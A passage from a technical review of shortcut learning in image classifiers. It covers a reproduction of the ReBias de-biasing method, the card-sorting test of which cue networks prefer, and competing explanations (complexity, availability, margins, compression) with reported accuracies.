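Chakraborty and Das reran the digit and photograph experiments for a reproducibility challenge, using the released code and a single graphics card with 8 GB of memory. They also extended the digit experiment to weaker correlations. The table shows their unbiased accuracies, with the original figures in brackets.

| ρ | Vanilla | RUBi | ReBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 10.17 (10.4) | 10.36 (13.7) | 21.11 (22.7) |
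| 0.997 | 48.55 (33.4) | 35.49 (43.0) | 61.99 (64.2) |
| 0.995 | 73.04 (72.1) | 65.81 (90.4) | 75.79 (76.0) |
| 0.990 | 88.05 (89.1) | 84.41 (93.6) | 87.61 (88.1) |
| 0.980 | 93.60 | 92.66 | 93.48 |
| 0.950 | 96.87 | 96.64 | 96.54 |
| 0.900 | 98.09 | 97.89 | 97.90 |
| 0.850 | 98.41 | 98.46 | 98.24 |

The reproduced ReBias scores are within about two points of the originals. Some baseline scores differ much more, although Chakraborty and Das state that all their digit results are within 1% of the originals. RUBi at ρ = 0.995 scores almost 25 points lower, so it clearly trails ReBias instead of clearly leading it. The vanilla network at ρ = 0.997 scores 15 points higher, and the apparent benefit of ReBias at that setting falls from 31 points to 13. A large difference there is not very surprising, because the original vanilla score had a standard error of 12.1.

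The baselines have other problems. Bahng and colleagues adapted RUBi and LearnedMixin from language tasks, and Chakraborty and Das report that the released LearnedMixin code does not combine the two models' predictions as the original method does. The code for HEX was unavailable. The comparison between ReBias and these methods is therefore much less certain than the comparison with vanilla training.

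At ρ = 0.99 and below, vanilla training does as well as ReBias or slightly better. Chakraborty and Das think this weakens the central claim, since a dataset in which 90% or more of the digits follow the colour rule is still heavily biased. Another interpretation is that this network can learn to read digits from a few hundred counterexamples, so ReBias has no shortcut to remove. Using it anyway lowers accuracy by less than half a point. The correlation level at which vanilla training catches up also depends on the task and the network. In the coloured-digit experiment of Nam and colleagues, vanilla training did far worse at the same correlation level.

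The photograph experiment failed. The graphics card could hold only 16 images per batch instead of 128, and the gradients of ReBias exploded after the first epoch. Chakraborty and Das tried adding up gradients over eight batches before each update, and also tried other optimisers and kernel widths, but nothing worked. The ReBias team confirmed that HSIC needs large batches and that adding up gradients does not replace them. HSIC compares images only within a batch, and a batch of 128 contains 8,128 pairs, while eight batches of 16 contain only 960.

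The failure therefore does not refute the original result, but it shows that the method needs more memory than ordinary training. Some other photograph results also look wrong. The vanilla network, which does not use HSIC, scored 5.89% on ImageNet-A instead of 24.9%. BagNet18 has an ordinary accuracy of 79.91% and an unbiased accuracy of zero, which is hardly possible for one network on one set of images. Chakraborty and Das had to assemble the nine classes themselves, and something in the data or the evaluation probably differed from the original.

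### What a small receptive field captures

ReBias uses BagNet18 because image networks had been found to rely on texture, but Burgert and colleagues dispute that finding. They point out that in the images with conflicting shape and texture, the transferred texture brought colours and pieces of outline with it. It covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the picture. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

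In their own experiment, they suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To suppress texture, they smoothed away fine detail while mostly preserving edges. To suppress shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces.

| Suppressed cue | Accuracy kept by a standard ResNet-50 | Accuracy kept by people |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | 80% | 98% |
| Global shape (3×3 grid) | 83% | 97% |
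| Local shape (6×6 grid) | 28% | 76% |
| Colour | 92% | 100% |

The images were 224 pixels wide, so the pieces measured about 75 pixels in the coarse grid and 37 in the fine one. The standard network apparently depends on structures that usually survive in a 75-pixel piece but not in a 37-pixel one. BagNet18 has a receptive field of 43 pixels, close to the smaller size, so it can presumably detect fur, colour and small parts such as an eye, but only some of the local shape that a standard network uses. The names of the texture clusters in the ReBias paper fit this view, since the dominant cluster is "face" for dogs, cats and monkeys and "eye" for birds.

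This is an inference, since Burgert and colleagues did not test a BagNet. They acknowledge that smoothing leaves some texture behind and that shuffling creates artificial edges, which may themselves reduce accuracy.

If the inference is right, ReBias discourages a network from relying on any small details, including parts of the animal that belong to the signal. It can still be useful where small details mislead, and the better score on ImageNet-A may be an example. But it would suit fields such as satellite and aerial imaging badly, because Burgert and colleagues found that networks for these images depend heavily on texture, which often distinguishes farmland from housing. They also found that a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62% of its accuracy on the 6×6 grid, so better training can considerably reduce the dependence on local shape without any biased network.

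### Noise in comparisons of de-biasing methods

In *BiasBed* (2023), Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues examined how reliably researchers can compare methods for reducing texture bias. They ran ordinary training and seven alternative methods, which did not include ReBias, ten times each. Accuracy on unusual images fluctuated widely, even between neighbouring epochs of one run. Ordinary training scored 32.6% on edge drawings if they picked the epoch that did best on those drawings, but 22.6% if they picked the one that did best on ordinary validation images. On test sets that truly differed from the training data, none of the seven alternatives beat ordinary training by a statistically significant margin.

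Kalischek and colleagues stress that this does not prove the methods are equal, because more test sets might reveal a difference. Their warning applies most directly to the Mimetics result, where the test videos differ greatly from the training videos and there were only three runs. A second dataset is also called Biased MNIST, but it contains several bias cues at once, so scores on it are not comparable with those above.

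### Recent results

The original Biased MNIST is still widely used. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) applies it to diffusion models, which generate images instead of classifying them. The most detailed recent comparison of classifiers comes from De Moura Matos and colleagues, whose pruning method removes units from a trained network. The table lists unbiased accuracies from their paper. The last two methods in the table, bias-contrastive and bias-balanced learning, are used together.

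| Method | Bias labels in training? | ρ = 0.997 | ρ = 0.995 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | no | 66.1 | 75.1 | 88.9 |
| ReBias | no | 65.8 | 75.4 | 88.4 |
| Learning from Failure | no | 63.7 | 90.3 | 95.1 |
| Pruning with guessed labels | no | 90.4 | 92.0 | 95.8 |
| Pruning | yes | 90.8 | 92.2 | 96.1 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | yes | 95.9 | 96.3 | 98.1 |
| Bias-contrastive and bias-balanced learning | yes | 97.3 | 97.7 | 98.1 |

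The vanilla row matters most for ReBias. De Moura Matos and colleagues used the same four-layer architecture as Bahng and colleagues, but trained it with stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimiser than Adam, and with smaller batches. At ρ = 0.997 it reached 66.1%, compared with 33.4% in the original paper and 48.55% in the reproduction. That equals the ReBias score. At this setting, then, a change in ordinary training can bring as much as the HSIC penalty did. (The same paper gives RUBi 43.0% at 0.995 and 90.4% at 0.997, apparently the original figures in the wrong order.)

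The original ReBias result of 22.7% holds up best at ρ = 0.999, because the vanilla network still scores only 10.0% there. Pruning alone reaches 15.7%, even with bias labels, and an earlier pruning method with access to unbiased data reaches 19.9%. De Moura Matos and colleagues conclude that the vanilla network may not contain a part that reads digits well. Fine-tuning the pruned network raises accuracy to 60.5%, with large variation between runs. This step also needs bias labels, because it gives each of the roughly 60 exceptional digits about 9,000 times the weight of an ordinary one.

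At the other settings, pruning with guessed labels, which come from a briefly trained network, scores less than half a point below pruning with true labels. However, both versions use an unbiased validation set to choose the final network, and a practitioner may not have one. Without that set, the version with guessed labels still scores between 90.0% and 95.4%.

ReBias does less well on Corrupted-CIFAR10, where the bias cue is a type of image corruption, such as fog, that usually appears with one class of object. When 99.5% of training images follow this pattern, De Moura Matos and colleagues report scores of 22.27% for ReBias, 22.03% for vanilla training and 28.57% for Learning from Failure. When 95% follow it, ReBias scores 43.43%, below both vanilla training at 47.18% and Learning from Failure at 50.27%.

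Other recent work has moved to large pretrained models. In *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) look for unknown biases without using bias labels. They group the images of each class in several feature spaces and combine the results, since a bias that is obscure in one space may be clear in another.

In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) use CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. They leave its image features unchanged and learn only a linear map on top. They tested this on several datasets, including the action photographs on which Nam and colleagues had measured 59.74% accuracy for ReBias. A plain linear classifier on CLIP features reaches 96.13% there when 1% of the training pictures conflict with the bias. The training splits may differ, but most of this improvement must come from the pretrained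 features. The classifier is still biased, with only 70.42% accuracy on the worst group of pictures. The linear map raises this to 83.10%.

A harder test, UrbanCars, has two bias cues, the background and an object beside the car. Plain training on CLIP features gets 38.71% accuracy in the worst group where both cues mislead. PRISM, which uses a language model to name the likely biases, gets 3.23%, and only 17.74% even when the researchers supply the correct names. Mertia and colleagues' method reaches 81.18%. They select pairs of images that belong to different classes but have very similar CLIP features. Of these pairs, 94.8% share a background or an object, compared with 18.1% of all pairs from different classes. The linear map then pushes the selected pairs apart, much as the HSIC penalty in ReBias separates images that the biased network represents as alike.

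## Which cue a network picks when several work equally well

ReBias requires someone to know in advance which cue a network will wrongly adopt. Scimeca and colleagues studied what determines this. A stronger correlation with the label can affect which cue a network picks, and so can a class that dominates the data. The researchers removed such differences, so any remaining preference had to come from the cues and the networks themselves.

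### The card-sorting test

WCST-ML, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test for Machine Learners, is named after a clinical test of how well people switch from one sorting rule to another. Suppose the pictures show squares, ellipses and hearts in red, green and blue. The training set contains only red squares (label 1), green ellipses (label 2) and blue hearts (label 3). It is called a diagonal training set because these combinations lie on the diagonal of a grid of colours and shapes. Colour and shape each predict the label perfectly, so a network can reach zero training loss with either.

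The test uses all nine combinations. The table shows the answers of a network that has learned only colour, with the training combinations in bold.

| | Square | Ellipse | Heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| Green | 2 | **2** | 2 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | **3** |

If colour defines the right answer, all nine cells are correct. If shape does, every row should read 1, 2, 3, so only the three diagonal cells are correct. With $K$ cues of $L$ values each, the per-cue accuracy for cue $k$ is

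$$\mathrm{acc}_k(f) = \frac{1}{L^K}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_K} \Pr\left[f(X_{i_1,\dots,i_K}) = i_k\right],$$

where $X_{i_1,\dots,i_K}$ is a picture with those values. Proposition 1 of the paper states that this accuracy is 100% only if the network follows cue $k$ on every combination, and that such a network scores exactly $1/L$ for every other cue. The off-diagonal cells are an extreme case of the cross-bias setting, because their pairings never occur in training.

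The researchers applied the test to two datasets. DSprites consists of simple shapes on a black background, and the researchers added colour. They used four cues (colour, shape, scale and orientation) with three values each, and merged orientations that look identical, such as those of a square before and after a 90-degree turn. UTKFace has 33,488 face photographs with labels for age, gender and ethnicity. Gender has only two values, so they reduced the other cues to two as well.

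### What the networks adopted

The researchers trained three kinds of network, each from ten random initialisations: a feedforward network with five hidden layers, ResNet20 (a small convolutional network) and a Vision Transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. On DSprites, all three relied mainly on colour. The feedforward network and the transformer scored near 100% for colour and about 33.3% for everything else, as Proposition 1 predicts. ResNet20 favoured colour less strongly and made some use of scale, then shape, then orientation. When the researchers left colour out of the set of cues, scale became the dominant cue.

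On UTKFace, every architecture relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, though no cue dominated as colour had. Without ethnicity, gender came first. The networks reached almost 100% on the diagonal, but none of the three cues fully accounted for their answers, so Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the photographs contain another, unlabelled cue. The networks may also have combined the known cues. A majority vote of three binary cues would be perfect on the diagonal but score only 75% for each cue.

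*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up, repeated the test with 100 networks of another type, ResNet-18. All 100 scored highest for colour on the coloured shapes and for ethnicity on UTKFace. This confirms which cue ranks first but doesn't show how strong the preference is, because each network is counted only under its highest-scoring cue.

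Per-cue accuracy also measures only what affects the output. In an experiment by Shah and colleagues in 2020, each input joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and both halves predicted the label. The networks' answers depended entirely on the digit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examines the top-ranked components of networks trained on this task and finds that the networks do pick up the photograph. A cue that doesn't affect the output may therefore still be present inside a network.

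### Three ways to compare solutions

Scimeca and colleagues then looked for the cause in parameter space, where each point is one setting of all the network's weights. A solution for a dataset is a point where the loss on that dataset is almost zero. Every colour solution and every shape solution also solves the diagonal training set, but no point can be both a colour solution and a shape solution. If colour solutions take up much more of the space than shape solutions, training may be more likely to reach one.

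Ordinary training on the diagonal set rarely produces a solution that uses an averted cue such as orientation. The researchers therefore trained ResNet20 on all cue combinations, labelled by orientation. They did the same for the preferred cues to keep the comparison fair.

They first measured the shape of the loss surface. Starting from a solution, they moved the weights along two random directions and plotted the loss on the diagonal data. The surface was wide and flat around the colour solution, but steep and narrow around the orientation solution. Flatness matters because, as *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains, a minimum that is twice as flat along each of $N$ parameters has $2^N$ times the volume. The same paper adds that many small minima can together have a large volume, so one plot cannot show how common a type of solution is. The evidence for faces is mixed. The ethnicity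 solution was slightly flatter than the age solution, but according to a numerical estimate of curvature in the appendix, the gender solution is steeper than the age solution, even though networks prefer gender.

The second measure was the basin of attraction, the region from which training leads back to the same cue. The researchers added a random change $v$ to a solution's weights, trained the network for 50 epochs and recorded how large $v$ had to be before the network no longer followed the original cue. Colour solutions returned to colour even after large changes, while solutions for the other three cues gradually turned into colour solutions as the change grew. On faces, the basins followed the preference order, but after a large change the networks did not settle on any clear cue within the 50 epochs. A very large change is much like a new random initialisation, so testing with very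 large changes partly repeats the first experiment.

Finally, they connected preferred solutions to averted ones by curves along which the diagonal loss stays near zero. A movable third point bends each curve to avoid high loss. Somewhere along the curve, the network has to switch cues. Between colour and orientation, it switched near the orientation end, so colour covered most of the curve. Between ethnicity and gender, the ethnicity part was longer. This fits the idea that preferred solutions are more abundant, but it is weaker evidence than the basins because a curve is a one-dimensional sample of a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions.

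### Simple cues and random weights

The paper explains the abundance of colour solutions by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. The complexity of a cue is then that of the simplest function that predicts it with very little error:

$$K(p_{Y\mid X}) = \min_{\mathcal L(f;X,Y)<\delta} K(f).$$

No algorithm can compute this quantity in general. As a substitute, Scimeca and colleagues varied the width of ResNet20 and counted the parameters of the smallest version that got fewer than 1% of the training labels wrong.

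| Cue | Parameters needed | Place in ResNet20's preferences | Place by basin size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1.2K | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4.6K | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17.6K | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | over 273K | 4 | 4 |

No network they tried could fully memorise orientation. The parameter counts match the preference order exactly, while the basin sizes put shape before scale.

The link between complexity and abundance comes from earlier work by Valle-Pérez and colleagues. If someone draws a network's weights at random, the probability that it computes the function $f$ obeys, approximately,

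$$p(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $a>0$ and $b$ do not depend on $f$. With $a=1$, for example, ten extra bits of complexity lower the upper limit by a factor of 1,024. Complex functions must therefore be rare. Researchers had used this simplicity bias to explain why networks with far more parameters than training examples still do well on new data. Scimeca and colleagues argue that the same bias causes shortcuts, since a simple cue helps only as long as it keeps predicting the label.

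Shinoda and colleagues applied the approach to question answering in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022). They found that models preferentially learned cues such as the position of the answer in the text, or words that correlate with a label. The loss surface was flatter around these solutions too, so the pattern is not limited to coloured shapes.

### How well the explanation holds up

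The match between complexity and preference is based on four synthetic cues, and a random ordering of four cues would match one time in 24. The researchers did not estimate the complexity of any face cue. Parameter count is also a rough proxy for complexity. The estimates rise almost fourfold from colour to scale and again from scale to shape, as they would if each network were twice as wide as the last. They depend on ResNet20 and on whether training succeeds, so they partly measure how easily this kind of network learns a cue. The explanation is therefore somewhat circular, because it is supposed to explain ease of learning.

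Because all three of its architectures showed the same preference, the paper concludes that the preference depends on the cues alone. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, give reason to doubt this. They trace the simplicity bias to the ReLU, the function most networks apply between layers, which sets negative values to zero. When they replaced it with functions learned for a particular dataset, they could steer networks towards different image features. The preference may look universal because common architectures use ReLU or a similar function.

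Another gap is that the bound concerns random weights, whereas gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The argument therefore requires something like the volume hypothesis, which holds that training finds solutions that generalise well mainly because such solutions fill most of the space of solutions. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested this with networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. They estimated how many weight settings fit all the training images and how accurate those settings are on test images. For their basic network on handwritten digits, a typical random solution reached 28.5% test accuracy with 30 training images and 75.0% with 600, compared with 58.7% and 88.5% for gradient descent. The difference generally shrank with more training data but did not disappear.

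Theoretical results are also divided. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network, and proves that the volume hypothesis fails when the network is wide compared with its depth and holds when it is deep compared with its width. Neither study looked at competing cues. The direct test would be to sample random weights that fit a diagonal training set and count how many follow colour, but this quickly requires too much computation. According to Pakman and colleagues, earlier researchers who guessed weights until they fitted the data managed at most 32 training examples.

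### Availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They embedded two cues in synthetic vectors of 100 numbers and made one more available by multiplying it by a larger factor. When both cues were 90% reliable, networks favoured the amplified one. With enough amplification, they favoured it even when it was less reliable, and this preference was stronger in deeper networks.

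Their theory uses the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that describes the training of very wide networks. Let $a_i$ be the amplification of cue $i$ and let $\mu_i$ be a number that rises with its predictivity. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the difference in sensitivity to the two cues has the sign of

$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2.$$

Equally predictive cues have equal $\mu$, so the network relies on the more available one. A linear network has no such bias. The derivation assumes little variation within each class and replaces the kernel with a quadratic approximation, but its predictions match the experiments.

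One of these experiments is hard to explain by complexity alone. Each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each object predicted the label. Reading the colour of a circle should be about as simple as reading the colour of a square, yet ResNet18 favoured the larger object, sometimes even when it was less predictive. DSprites cannot separate the complexity account from the availability account, because colour is both simpler and more available than orientation. Colour affects every pixel of an object, while rotation changes mainly those near its edge.

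Other evidence favours availability. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds that networks first learn the features with the greatest variance in the raw data. Colour alone accounted for 25.43% of the variance in its two-class set of coloured digits. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) develops a measure of availability for real pictures. This measure was higher for the shortcut than for the true label in a set of bird photographs and a set of celebrity portraits.

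### Margins

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that simplicity bias describes what networks learn early in training but does not explain why they fail to learn a more reliable cue later. Their own explanation is based on the margin, which is the model's output multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1. Gradient descent on cross-entropy pushes a linear model towards the solution whose smallest margin across the training examples is as large as possible for a given size of weights.

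In one example, a reliable cue equals the label $y$, and a shortcut $z$ agrees with it 90% of the time. The input contains $y$, $10z$ and 298 noise values. Because the shortcut is ten times larger, it needs only a tenth of the weight to produce the same margin. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, but scored below 40% when the shortcut's correlation was reversed. It had used the shortcut for most examples and memorised the exceptions from their noise.

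A diagonal training set has no exceptions, so the theorem by Puli and colleagues does not cover it, but the margin argument still gives a prediction. If $z=y$ throughout and one ignores the noise, the smallest weights that give a margin of 1 are $10/101$ for the shortcut and $1/101$ for the reliable cue. The shortcut then contributes 100 times as much to the output as the reliable cue. Puli and colleagues' remedy, which rewards equal margins on all examples, would not help here, since either cue alone gives equal margins. On the bird photographs, which do include exceptions, the remedy raised accuracy on the worst group from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, depending on the version.

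Lim and colleagues show that margins cannot fully explain which cue a network picks. They analysed linear networks trained with squared error, which does not reward ever larger margins, and found that the more common cue still had more influence on the output.

### The amount of data

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, keep the idea of complexity but weigh it against accuracy. They treat a network as if it were compressing the training labels. The total cost of a model $p$ on $N$ examples is, up to a constant,

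$$L(p) + N\,D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label caused by its errors. A complex but accurate cue becomes worthwhile once $N$ is large enough. If it costs 5,000 bits more to describe and saves a quarter of a bit per label, to take invented numbers, the switch comes at 20,000 examples.

They tested this on digits with a colour and a watermark, both of which could help predict the label. Across their settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. More data did not always help, because with enough examples networks moved from the digit to the watermark, which was harder to learn but more predictive in training. On a diagonal set every cue has $D=0$, so networks should pick the simplest one at any $N$, as Scimeca and colleagues found for colour. The account assumes that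 a model uses one cue at a time, whereas the networks shifted gradually. It also estimates $L$ from how quickly a network learns, so it is still circular.

Two changes to the coloured shapes could help separate the accounts. One shrinks the colour to a small dot on a white shape. The other adds 1% of examples in which the label follows shape rather than colour, then enlarges the dataset while keeping the proportions fixed. Nobody has reported these experiments in this form, so the table gives inferences from each account.

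| Account | Colour shrinks to a dot | Dataset with 1% exceptions grows |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity, Scimeca and colleagues | colour still wins if a tiny network can memorise it | no clear prediction |
| Availability, Hermann and colleagues | shape gains | little change |
| Margins, Puli and colleagues | shape gains | shape gains when noise can no longer fit the exceptions |
| Compression, Marty and colleagues | shape gains if networks learn the dot more slowly | shape wins beyond a certain size |

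### Ethnicity as an easy cue

Scimeca and colleagues conclude from the face results that people have to intervene to prevent socially harmful biases, because networks tend to use ethnicity when ethnicity and age predict a label equally well. The preference itself is well supported on UTKFace, where it appeared in three architectures and again in the follow-up.

It is much less certain why networks favour ethnicity on UTKFace. The paper suggests that they readily use skin colour, much as they use colour in DSprites, but it reports no experiment that isolates skin colour. The follow-up offers some support from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where all 100 networks relied on pale skin rather than an oval face. The grouping may also matter, because the researchers divided age into intervals, and people just either side of a boundary look much alike, which makes age a harder cue.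 Cues in real datasets will rarely be equally predictive, so the order on UTKFace does not show which cue a hiring or medical model would use. Such models are worth checking even if the complexity theory is wrong, because a network that uses ethnicity can do harm.

Changing which cue a network picks was also difficult. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues trained groups of networks with a reward for disagreeing on face images in which the cues no longer went together. In the most successful version, 38% of the networks switched from ethnicity to gender or age, but average accuracy on the original kind of data fell from 92.0% to 84.7%. When generated images replaced the real ones, at most 23% switched.
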